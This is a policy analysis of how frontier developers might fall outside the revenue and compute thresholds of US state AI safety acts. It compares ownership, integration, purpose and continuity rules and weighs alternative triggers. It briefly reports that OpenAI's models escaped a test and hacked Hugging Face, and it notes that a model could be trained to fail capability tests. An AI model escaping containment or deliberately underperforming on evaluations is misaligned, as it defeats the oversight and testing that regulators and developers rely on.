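The actual count is hard to establish. The Epoch AI list that includes Inflection-2 has 33 models above 10^25 operations, but gives only two an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch's likely range for it runs from half to twice the 10^26 threshold. Several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate because their developers didn't publish enough for Epoch to calculate one. A later Epoch summary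 lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

Even a good estimate of training compute often can't settle a model's legal status. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says that its most reliable compute figures may be wrong by a factor of three, its middle group by a factor of ten and its speculative ones by a factor of thirty. So the true figure behind a reliable estimate of 5 × 10^25 could be 1.5 × 10^26. A developer near the threshold could say that it was below, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise.

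Grok-3 is the closest real example of a frontier model from a company with low sales. When xAI released it in February 2025, the company was less than two years old and sold very little. No safety law applied to it yet. If the present acts had been in force, the affiliate rule would probably have made xAI a large developer anyway, because Musk also controlled the social network X, which had sales in the billions. He merged X into xAI the following month and then merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026. Each merger made xAI's coverage under the acts more certain by making it part of a larger group.

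### Well-funded developers with low revenue

Several laboratories have raised billions of dollars before selling much. The table shows the latest firm figures for four of them. The figures for the first three date from 2025, and those companies may have raised or released more since.

| Developer | Money raised | Revenue | Models and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 | None known | None released by the end of 2025 |
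| Thinking Machines Lab | About $2 billion in July 2025 | Undisclosed | Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models (October 2025) |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion in October 2025 | Undisclosed | Announced plans for open-weight frontier models |
| DeepSeek | About $22 billion in two rounds in 2026 | $400 million to $500 million a year (July 2026) | V4.1-Flash, with open weights (September 2026) |

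A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so any of them could pay for a frontier model with investors' money alone. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case, because its founders said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Former OpenAI researchers lead the company, and it could train models above the compute threshold for years without approaching the revenue threshold. It was founded in June 2024, before SB 53 existed, so it plainly didn't adopt this plan to avoid the state acts, but the effect under the acts would be the same as if it had.

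The most recent public figures are for DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that first took money from outside investors in 2026. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026) reports a first round of $7 billion and annual revenue of $400 million to $500 million. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the company raised another $15 billion in October after twice increasing its target. The October round is at least thirty times DeepSeek's annual revenue.

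DeepSeek's revenue could fall on either side of the threshold. Rhodium's September estimate put its annualised revenue at $500 million. Zhang's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, reports that Epoch's estimate was about twice as high. Neither figure can be compared directly with the threshold, because annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, while the acts use actual sales in a calendar year, which can be about half as much for a fast-growing company.

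DeepSeek's status could depend on the affiliate rule. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, originally funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He holds a stake worth about $36 billion, roughly half the company at the $71 billion valuation it sought in July. If he controls both companies, the fund's fees count towards the $500 million threshold. Tencent and Alibaba have also invested, but their much larger revenues probably don't count because most outside investors received limited rights.

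DeepSeek's known models are still well below the compute threshold. A common approximation for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of one, and the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

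Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that the newer model has 552 billion parameters but gives no figure for its training compute. If it uses the same share of its parameters for each token as V3 did, about 30 billion would be active. DeepSeek would then have needed to train it on nearly 550 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 37 times as many tokens as it used for V3. Reinforcement learning also adds operations, but it would have to add an enormous number for the total to reach 10^26.

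Published figures show no developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations while having sales below $500 million. There could still be one, because Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, before the latest Chinese models, and Safe Superintelligence could have trained a large model without releasing it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, had annualised revenue of $1 billion in September 2026 by Rhodium's count, but its status in 2026 depends on its 2025 sales. If those were below $500 million and it trained K3 above the threshold, Moonshot would be in the lower tier.

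People also use Chinese developers' models more widely than the developers' low revenue suggests. Zhang reports Epoch's estimate that only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. The rest goes to other companies that run the published parameters on their own computers. If a developer received the same share and had no other revenue, customers could spend $6.25 billion a year on its models before its own revenue reached $500 million.

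The change can happen within weeks of a release. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, published the parameters of its GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and sold access at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twelve competitors were selling the same model a day later, and 26 by mid-September. Over twenty days, Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent, and its daily volume fell by 70 per cent while total use of the model rose by 17 per cent. An open-weight release therefore limits a developer's revenue without limiting use of the model, and it requires no change in corporate structure.

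Z.ai is unlikely to have wanted to lose these sales. Moonshot has tried to prevent the same loss through Kimi K3's licence. Any company that sells access to the model and, together with related companies, has more than $20 million in yearly revenue must make a separate commercial agreement with Moonshot. Zhang cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue that the American cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3.

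### Pressures against separation

The need for capital makes it hard to keep frontier development small for long. Epoch estimates that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, a hundred times the revenue threshold. A developer can begin with investors' money, as Safe Superintelligence did, but investors usually expect sales eventually. DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Public shareholders are unlikely to accept lower revenue to avoid an audit in Illinois. Rhodium finds that Chinese laboratories' expansion depends on the stock market staying favourable, because their revenue doesn't cover their spending.

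A large parent could solve the money problem by funding a separate developer, but it would then have to give up control of the researchers. The licence-and-hire deals show how much large companies will pay for that control. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for Character.AI's licence and team, enough to cover 135 years of safety duties at $20 million a year. A parent could keep the researchers and lend them to the developer, but shared staff would be evidence that the parent still ran the developer or had trained the model itself.

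Customers provide a weaker check than one might expect, although a bank or hospital may want a supplier with a published safety framework and a large company behind it. Within three weeks of GLM 5.3 Flash's release, most of its use on OpenRouter had moved from its developer, Z.ai, to companies that only host the model. Only eight of the 26 competing hosts charged less than Z.ai, so price doesn't fully explain the shift. Some customers may have wanted a faster service or a host outside China. Whatever their reasons, they were choosing a host rather than demanding that the developer take on safety duties. Customers seem to care more about who else might see their data, as Scale found when Meta bought its stake in the company.

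Public commitments make it more embarrassing for a company to quietly separate its frontier work. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has publicly asked for the act to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) would find it hard to explain moving its frontier work outside the act a year later. But OpenAI reversed its position on the law in about a year, and it could do so again. Such commitments also don't restrain new laboratories that never made them.

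Established developers can limit their duties more cheaply by lobbying over what the law requires. They lobbied over SB 53, whose sponsor dropped the audit and accepted a higher revenue threshold. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar dispute in Massachusetts, where a Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, compared with once a year in Illinois. The companies openly disagree about the proposal, and while they can still hope to change or defeat it, they have little reason to pay for a new corporate structure.

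## Rules that count separate companies as one

The state AI acts add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, but they don't define "control", the word on which the addition depends. Legislatures and regulators elsewhere have tried four kinds of rule for the same problem: setting a percentage of ownership, looking at how closely the companies work together, asking why the companies are separate, and keeping a company under supervision after it changes its form.

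### Ownership percentages

The EU reserves some subsidies and lighter rules for small and medium-sized companies. Under the *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (European Commission, 2003), such a company has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or total assets of up to €43 million. An investor with 25 per cent or more of the capital or votes is a "partner", and the company must add a share of the partner's staff, turnover and assets to its own, in proportion to the partner's stake. An investor with most of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or a contractual right to a dominant influence is "linked", and the company must add all of that investor's staff, turnover and assets.

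This sliding scale would settle several cases that the state acts leave open. If a parent with $40 billion in revenue holds 40 per cent of a developer, $16 billion counts, and nobody has to decide whether the parent's vetoes amount to control. The scale uses capital or votes, whichever is greater, so it also covers large nonvoting stakes like Meta's 49 per cent of Scale AI.

The simplest way around the EU definition is to hold 24.9 per cent of the developer, which adds none of the parent's figures to the developer's. A chain of minority stakes also works, because only partners immediately above or below the developer count. If the parent owns 45 per cent of an investment company that owns 45 per cent of the developer, and dominates neither, the parent's $40 billion is not counted. Putting a wholly owned holding company between the parent and the developer would not help, because the Commission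 adds all the figures of companies linked to a partner.

A family can also own several companies that hold no shares in each other. The definition links companies through people only if the companies operate in the same or neighbouring markets. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice read that rule broadly in a dispute over an investment subsidy to HaTeFo, a German plastics manufacturer. According to Lexxion's *SMEs Linked through Natural Persons*, one man held 24.8 per cent of HaTeFo, his wife 62.8 per cent and a fellow manager 12.4 per cent. The man and his mother owned a second company in equal shares, and he and the fellow manager ran both companies. The second company took all of HaTeFo's orders, directed its technical work and did its research, and HaTeFo used one of the second company's bank accounts.

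The two companies had none of the formal links in the definition. The court said they could still count as linked because the family appeared to run them as a single economic unit, even without a finding that the family had meant to get around the definition. The judgment makes the definition harder to avoid, but a company can no longer be sure of its status from its shareholder list alone.

Under American sanctions law, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and companies on its list. It also treats a company's property as frozen if listed persons together own 50 per cent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, so two listed owners with 25 per cent each are enough. OFAC has traditionally not counted control without ownership.

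Export controls show what happens without such a rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Legally distinct subsidiaries of a listed company used to be exempt unless they were listed separately. According to the bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), this approach could encourage listed companies to set up new ones to evade the controls, and the bureau kept having to publish rules to add affiliates. In September 2025 it therefore adopted the Treasury's 50 per cent test. It also told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that requires further checks.

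The new test applied for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. The suspension is therefore poor evidence that the test failed, and six weeks was too short to show whether it worked.

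The bureau still considers who owns a subsidiary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese group can't avoid the rule by renting computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore.

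A sanctioned owner can reduce their stake to below 50 per cent on paper by giving shares to relatives or trusts. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how the Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations, one for each of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations, and it stopped the foundations' money from moving through American banks.

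The largest penalty in this area was against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that managed a $20 million investment for Suleiman Kerimov, another Russian businessman. After OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in 2018, the firm's lawyers advised that the investment vehicle was not frozen because no sanctioned person nominally owned half of it. OFAC (2025) found that the advice was wrong, since Kerimov kept an interest through a Delaware trust, and fined the firm the maximum of $215,988,868. The firm's managers knew the money was Kerimov's, because they had visited him in France to win the investment and later consulted his nephew about selling it.

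### How closely the companies work together

American employment law can treat several companies as one "integrated employer" without requiring a set ownership percentage. Courts and agencies consider whether the companies' operations are interrelated, whether they share managers, whether one office controls labour relations, and whether they have common owners or finances. No single factor is decisive, though many courts give the most weight to control of labour relations. A group can therefore improve its chances of being treated as separate companies by letting each subsidiary hire and dismiss its own staff.

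The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this test for discrimination cases in *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999). A Katy subsidiary had too few employees for federal discrimination law to apply unless the court also counted employees elsewhere in the group. Federal law exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees from most such claims, and those with fewer than 20 from age discrimination claims. Judge Richard Posner wrote that Congress had wanted to spare tiny employers the cost of learning a complicated law and defending lawsuits. He saw no reason to deny a company the exemption just because it shared services with its parent, since an independent small firm could buy the same services by contract.

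Under Posner's ruling, an employee could have the group counted as one company by showing any of three things: that ordinary company law allowed a court to disregard the separation between its companies, that the group had split up to avoid the discrimination laws, or that the parent had directed the discriminatory act. Katy's employee could show none of these and lost.

Under *Papa*, a wholly owned AI laboratory could count as small even if its parent had $40 billion in revenue. The state acts already prevent this by counting every affiliate under common control. Posner's reasoning is also a poor fit for safety rules, because a laboratory in a rich group can afford to write a safety framework even if it is legally separate from its parent.

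French law goes further than the American test. If several companies form an "economic and social unit" with at least 50 employees, they must set up a joint works council. Courts look for both economic unity (usually concentrated management and similar or complementary businesses) and social unity (such as similar working conditions or staff who move between the companies). French courts began developing the idea in 1970, at first applying it to employers who had divided their businesses fraudulently, and later stopped requiring fraud.

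However, the unit exists only once the companies and unions agree that it does, or someone persuades a court. Until then each company counts only its own staff, so an employer can delay the obligations of a larger company for years by doing nothing. Some workers can't prove the size of even one employer, as Askenazy and colleagues documented, and they will find it harder still to prove that four companies should count as one employer.

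In Britain, a business must register for value-added tax once its taxable sales over a year exceed £90,000. A couple might try to stay below that threshold by having the husband run the bar of a pub and the wife sell the food. The tax authority can direct, without waiting for a complaint, that the two count as one business if the separation is artificial. It judges this by the financial, economic and organisational links between them. The couple then owe the tax jointly.

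Until 1997 the authority also had to be satisfied that avoiding registration was a main reason for the arrangement. Parliament replaced that condition with the test of close links. A direction still applies only from the date it is made or later, so the couple keep what they saved before it. They can also defeat a direction by actually separating the businesses, with different staff, suppliers, accounts and prices, but then they bear the costs of running two businesses.

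### Why the companies are separate

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, included an anti-avoidance rule based on purpose. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met. The companies must have taken steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" when designing their structure, and the resulting structure must have made it harder for the state to obtain penalties, damages or an injunction.

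The clause determined who would pay for a violation, not which companies the bill covered. The bill had no revenue test for a group to avoid, but a group could train the model in a subsidiary with almost no assets. If a run cost $100 million in computing power, the penalty for a first serious violation could reach $10 million, which such a subsidiary couldn't pay. The clause would have let the state collect the full penalty from the parent. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, likewise summarizes the clause as a rule about "liable defendants".

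New York's RAISE Act began with nearly the same wording. The State Senate's March 2025 print required courts to disregard corporate formalities under the same two conditions. A later Senate print omits that clause and instead preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. California's SB 53 also lacks a clause on disregarding corporate formalities.

If a state added the SB 1047 clause to its present act, it could collect a $1 million penalty from the parent of a subsidiary that had no money. But the clause would not affect a company that had stayed below $500 million, because the company would still count as a small developer, and small developers face no civil penalties under the acts.

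The EU's Digital Markets Act has a purpose rule about which companies it covers. The act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services meet size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around those thresholds, and the European Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper.

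The Commission decided the best-known dispute over counting services by defining the services, not by applying Article 13. Apple told the Commission that it ran five separate app stores, one for each kind of device, and three separate Safari browsers, and that only the iPhone versions met the tests. In September 2023 the Commission treated the stores as one service and the browsers as another, because each did the same job on every device, and designated both. Because it defined the services this broadly, it never had to show why Apple had divided them as it did.

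### Staying under supervision after a change of form

Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act applies to companies because of what they used to be, regardless of purpose or present structure. It covers any bank holding company that had at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and had taken money from the government's main bank rescue programme, along with its successors. If such a company gives up its bank, the Federal Reserve continues to supervise it. Bankers call this the "Hotel California" rule, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave. Its obvious targets were Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had become bank holding companies during the 2008 crisis and might have wanted to stop being supervised afterwards.

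A company can ask the Financial Stability Oversight Council to release it, as Zions did in 2018. The rule therefore allows for harmless reorganisations, but the company has to get permission.

Any company that wasn't on the list in 2010 can still leave. Barclays and Deutsche Bank could remove bank holding company status from their American holding companies because neither had taken the rescue money. The insurer MetLife, which had declined the money, sold its bank's deposits and stopped being a bank holding company in 2013. The council then had to designate MetLife separately, in 2014, and a federal court overturned that decision in 2016. A continuity rule tied to one date becomes less useful every year because it doesn't cover companies that grow large later.

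### The American surtax exemption

The US corporate income tax had a purpose test for years before it had an aggregation rule, so the two can be compared. From 1952 to 1963 a corporation paid 30 per cent on its taxable income and a surtax of 22 per cent on income above $25,000. Congress meant the $25,000 surtax exemption for small businesses, but every corporation got one, even if the same owner held hundreds of corporations.

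Suppose a chain of 100 shops earned $2.5 million a year. As one corporation, it paid the surtax on all but $25,000. If it put each shop in its own corporation, and each earned $25,000, it paid no surtax at all and saved

0.22 × ($2,500,000 − $25,000) = $544,500 a year.

As in the Japanese groups, the owner kept full control. Each extra corporation saved $5,500 a year and cost little more than filing fees and another set of accounts.

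Congress first tried tests based on the taxpayer's purpose. A 1943 law let the tax authority deny the exemption if someone had acquired a corporation mainly to avoid tax. A 1951 law covered transfers of property to new corporations, and required the taxpayer to prove that the exemption was not a major purpose. But the owner of a chain could plausibly answer that separate corporations protected the other shops if one was sued. Groups continued to multiply corporations, and in 1964 Congress let them keep several exemptions if they paid an additional 6 per cent tax on the first $25,000 of each corporation's income. At the new rates, an extra corporation still saved $5,000 a year.

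The Tax Reform Act of 1969 limited each group to one exemption, phased in so that the full limit applied from 1975. After that, creating a second corporation no longer gained a group another exemption. This history can't show how many corporations had existed only for the exemption, because there is no comparison group and tax rates changed in the same years. It does show that Congress, after 25 years with a purpose test in force, found that the test had not solved the problem, even though the taxpayer bore the burden of proof for part of that time.

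Owners still had reason to look for ways around the definition of a group. Two companies without a common parent counted as one group only if the same five or fewer people owned at least 80 per cent of each company and, counting only the smaller of each person's two stakes, more than half. Arthur Vogel owned 77.49 per cent of a fertiliser company and a larger share of a popcorn company. Richard Crain, who was not related to him, owned the rest of the fertiliser company but none of the popcorn company. The Treasury counted Crain's shares towards the 80 per cent. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not, because Crain had no stake in the popcorn company, so each company kept its own exemption.

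Because Vogel plainly ran both businesses, they would be affiliates under the AI acts on any reasonable reading of "control". A state that replaced that word with a high ownership percentage could therefore end up with a weaker rule than it has now.

### Uncertainty, innocent investors and proof of intent

The law firm Davis Polk argues against vague tests in its criticism of OFAC's guidance on sham transfers. Companies had relied on the 50 per cent rule because it depended only on ownership, which they could check. The guidance lists warning signs, including low prices, transfers to relatives, complex structures and sales close to the date of a sanction, but none is decisive. Davis Polk points out that honest sellers also tend to sell around that date, and that OFAC gives no example of how a company could clear itself of suspicion.

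This objection has merit, but the GVA case supports it less than Davis Polk suggests. Davis Polk complains that OFAC penalised companies that had followed legal advice. However, GVA's lawyers had also warned it that no sale could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly, and GVA then consulted his nephew about selling.

Uncertainty does less harm when the penalty for a mistake is smaller. A British business that misjudges whether it is artificially separate owes nothing under a direction until the authority issues one, while a firm that misjudges a sanctions question can face a fine of $200 million. A state could likewise apply its decisions about related AI companies only from the date it makes them, and let developers request rulings in advance. But a developer might then release a frontier model, perhaps with open weights, before the state decides. The state could make an exception and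 backdate decisions for companies that hid their ties from it.

A rule that decides coverage affects investors less than one that decides liability. If the state counts a 30 per cent investor's revenue as part of the developer's, the developer has to write the framework and hire the auditor, but the investor owes nothing. Under SB 1047's clause, an affiliate could have had to pay another company's penalty, which is a much better reason than coverage to require proof of deliberate avoidance.

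A coverage rule can still hurt a start-up if accepting corporate investment makes it subject to the rule. The EU definition partly avoids this by counting a company as independent even when a venture capital fund, university or institutional investor holds 25 per cent or more, provided that the investor is not linked to it. The definition also presumes that such investors have no dominant influence if they stay out of management. An AI statute could borrow both provisions, but it should not extend them to a fund belonging to a company that sells computing power to the developer or resells its model. Otherwise a large technology company could avoid being counted together with the developer by investing through its venture capital arm.

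Intent is hard to prove because a restructuring nearly always has a plausible commercial purpose too. Britain dropped its purpose condition, French courts stopped requiring fraud, and Congress replaced its tests with a limit on the whole group. These changes suggest that purpose works badly as the only test of whether companies count as one.

It can still work as a reserve power for schemes nobody foresaw. OFAC's warning signs adapt fairly easily to AI companies: a spin-off shortly before the first audit, a price far below the laboratory's value, a buyer with no AI experience, or a former parent that still chooses the training runs. Internal emails sometimes settle the question, but companies with good legal advice will write fewer revealing ones.

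### What each approach would add to the AI acts

An ownership clause could read: "Add to a developer's revenue all the revenue of any company that holds half or more of its capital or votes, and a proportionate part of the revenue of any company that holds a quarter or more. Treat holders that act together as one holder." It should supplement the present test of control. Otherwise, an investor could avoid being counted by holding 24 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the board. A developer with $50 million in sales would become large if a 25 per cent investor had more than $1.8 billion in revenue, because a quarter of that would bring the total above $500 million. To prevent avoidance through chains of minority stakes, the clause would also have to multiply percentages through each layer, which the EU definition doesn't do.

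An integration clause would give an authority a power like the British one: "The authority may direct that companies count as one developer if they share managers, researchers, computing power or finance so closely that they do not develop frontier models independently. Add together both their revenue and the computing power they use in training." The last sentence would close the gap in the present acts over affiliates' training compute. New York's new office could probably administer the clause most easily. In California the legislature would have to choose an agency and pay for investigators who understand how laboratories work.

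A purpose test could be worded: "Disregard any arrangement if one of its main purposes was to keep a developer out of the large category. If a large developer separates from its parent, the companies must show that they had another sufficient reason." The state could also add SB 1047's liability clause so that somebody can pay the penalty.

A continuity clause could read: "A large frontier developer remains large for three years after its revenue falls or it leaves a group, unless the authority releases it. So does any company that takes over its frontier models or most of the people who trained them." Because this clause would apply to every developer that becomes large in future, it would not become outdated as section 117 has. It would also remove most of the gain from moving a business into a new corporation with no revenue history. Three years is a guess at a period long enough to outlast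 a frontier model's commercial life but short enough to release a company that really has shrunk.

The table assumes a company with $40 billion in revenue and a developer with $50 million, and shows what each clause would change.

| Arrangement | Present acts | Ownership | Integration | Purpose | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% stake with vetoes and a computing contract; a founder holds the rest | Uncertain | Developer is large | Probably large | Large if the state proves avoidance | No change |
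| 15% stake with board seats and an exclusive computing contract | Uncertain | No change | Possibly large | Large if the state proves avoidance | No change |
| Real spin-off of a large developer to scattered shareholders | Probably leaves the category at once | No change | No change | Large unless the companies show another reason | Large for three years |
| Independent laboratory trains a model to order | Depends on the contract | No change | Possibly large | Large if the state proves avoidance | No change |
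| Company downloads a small laboratory's published parameters | No duties as a large developer | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A continuity rule does not cover a laboratory whose founders kept it outside the category from the start, a pattern that German boardroom law has failed to stop. Ownership and integration rules would cover such a laboratory only if it depended on a larger company. An independent developer with no sales, like Safe Superintelligence, would still count as small under all four rules.

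## Revenue, compute, spending and designation as triggers compared

A legislature that wants to cover an independent developer with almost no sales has to base safety duties on something other than revenue. It could measure the computing power used in training, the cost of that power, the company's spending on research, or what the model can do. It could also let an authority designate the companies or models that the authority considers dangerous enough to regulate.

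*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), by experts Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary." It recommends that lawmakers decide what a duty should achieve before they pick a number. On that principle, a duty to report incidents could start at a lower threshold than a duty to hire an auditor. The report also recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure itself, not only adjust the figure, as technology changes.

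In comments on a draft of that report, LawAI, a legal think tank, said a good definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. These goals can conflict. A definition based on revenue is clear but tracks risk poorly, while one based on dangerous capability targets the risk itself but is hard to word clearly.

### Six possible triggers

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because auditors and tax authorities already check it. But a laboratory funded by investors can keep its revenue low without making its models weaker.

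A compute test applies to a model regardless of its developer's finances. Developers can avoid it by distilling a larger model, sharing the training with another firm, or reporting a false count. Only the developer and its chip supplier know the true figure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 1047 placed obligations on computing providers, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. If cloud companies had to report very large training runs, a state would have a second source for the count.

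Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithms improve by around 400 per cent a year, so developers need about a fifth as much computing power each year for the same result. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. Meanwhile, the leading companies train larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind theirs.

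Compute cost was a second condition in both SB 1047 and New York's original act, with the threshold set at $100 million. SB 1047 priced each run at market rates for cloud computing, so a developer couldn't get under the threshold through a discount from a friendly supplier. But those rates fall over time, and a run that costs $120 million this year will drop below the threshold once they have fallen by more than a sixth, even though it produces the same model.

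Research spending is harder than revenue to reduce without giving something up, because a laboratory that really cuts its research to stay under a threshold will probably build a weaker model. This kind of avoidance therefore also reduces the danger. A laboratory can more easily label research as something else or have an independent partner pay for it. Tax filings offer a partial check on labelling, because American companies that claim the research tax credit want their research costs to look high. In a large technology company, however, accountants can reasonably disagree about how much of the research budget is for AI.

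A capability test would cover any model that shows dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, so a company couldn't avoid it by dividing itself. A developer could still train its model to do badly on the test questions, or choose easy tests, so evaluators would need full access to the model and some freedom in how they test it. A developer also can't know for certain before training whether the model will be covered, and somebody has to test the model to learn whether the testing rules apply to it. A low compute threshold could decide which models need the test. This is close to LawAI's recommendation to use compute as a first filter and capability evaluations as a complement.

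Designation relies on an authority's judgement, so a company can't escape it just by rearranging its accounts. The company can still lobby against the decision or challenge it in court, as MetLife successfully did when federal regulators designated it. The authority also needs enough information to notice a small laboratory, and it might use the power against companies the government dislikes. To guard against such misuse, Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), says regulators should treat equally capable models alike and let developers seek quick court review.

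*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on compute thresholds, lists other measures, including the number of users and the ways people use a model. User numbers would track misuse better than revenue does, but nobody counts the users of a model that anyone can download.

| Trigger | Cheapest ways to stay out | Who can check it | Wrongly covers | Misses | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sell little; separate the developer from its parent | Auditors and tax authorities | A large retailer with one unremarkable frontier model | Well-funded laboratories without sales | Growth and inflation bring in more companies |
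| Training compute | Distil a larger model; share the training; understate the count | The developer and its chip supplier | Models that have fallen behind | Efficient and distilled models | The same capability needs less compute each year |
| Compute cost | The same methods, plus discounts if the law doesn't use market prices | Anyone with the compute count and market prices | Expensive models with weak results | Models trained on cheap computing power | Falling prices take similar models out |
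| Research spending | Relabel costs; have an independent partner pay | Auditors, with tax filings as a partial check | Companies with large budgets and no dangerous model | Cheap copies of last year's best models | A fixed sum buys more capability each year |
| Model capability | Train the model to fail the tests; choose easy tests | Evaluators with full access | Models that are better at tests than at real tasks | Abilities that nobody tested | Tests wear out and need replacing |
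| Designation | Lobby or sue | The authority, if it can demand information | Companies that are out of favour | Developers the authority hasn't noticed | Keeps up only if the authority acts |

A law can combine several of these triggers, and how easily a developer can escape it depends on how they are combined as well as on the figures. If the law covers only developers that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold, a developer can escape by staying below either one, but it has to stay below both if exceeding one is enough.

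### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue that a company's characteristics, rather than those of any one model, should determine whether frontier AI rules apply to it. Their example of a trigger is a threshold for annual spending on AI research and development or on computing power. They would keep a smaller role for rules about models and their uses, but most duties would concern how a company works, such as its procedures for handling risk.

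Ball's own paper on private governance, from a few months earlier, gives several reasons for this. Developers update their models almost weekly, so it is often unclear when one model ends and the next begins. Legislators wrote many compute thresholds before developers began to use large amounts of reinforcement learning after the main training run, and Ball says those thresholds would have missed the resulting reasoning models. Future models may keep learning after release and never be finished. A rule about companies would also cover a developer's security and research practices and the models it uses only internally. It would not cover the small firms that a fixed compute threshold eventually brings in.

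These are good reasons to regulate more than individual models, but weaker reasons to use a spending threshold to decide who is regulated. By Ball's own estimate, an expensive capability costs about a tenth as much within a year. If a dangerous ability costs one company $1 billion to develop this year, another could develop it for about $100 million next year or $10 million the year after. The second company would be far below any spending threshold meant for the leading companies.

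Ball would probably answer that the leading companies matter most because new abilities appear in their models first. Governments can watch those companies to see what many others will soon be able to do, and prepare. A rule for the biggest spenders therefore helps if society can build defences in the year or two before an ability spreads. But if it can't, as may be true of some biological weapons, a small company that develops the ability later is just as dangerous, and only a rule about the model would cover it.

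Spending triggers are also vulnerable to corporate restructuring. Lawyers can create, divide or merge particular companies in weeks, although Ball is surely right that the company as a concept is "unlikely to go out of fashion so rapidly" as the model. Reorganising can split a company's yearly spending across several sets of accounts without changing its models' abilities. A law based on spending therefore needs a good rule for counting related companies together even more than a law based on compute does.

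Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, the proposal from which the California legislature took its original $100 million figure, gave as example thresholds yearly revenue of about $100 million or yearly research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The bill adopted only the revenue test. If it had included both, a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence could be a large developer without selling anything, but it would have to spend about $1 billion a year, a third of all the money it had raised by April 2025.

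The two approaches can be combined fairly easily. Every developer of a dangerous model could owe the duties that concern the model, such as testing it and reporting incidents, while only developers that spend heavily would owe the more expensive duties that concern the company. The state acts already have two such tiers, but they define the upper tier by revenue and require very little in the lower one.

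### The EU's presumption and designation power

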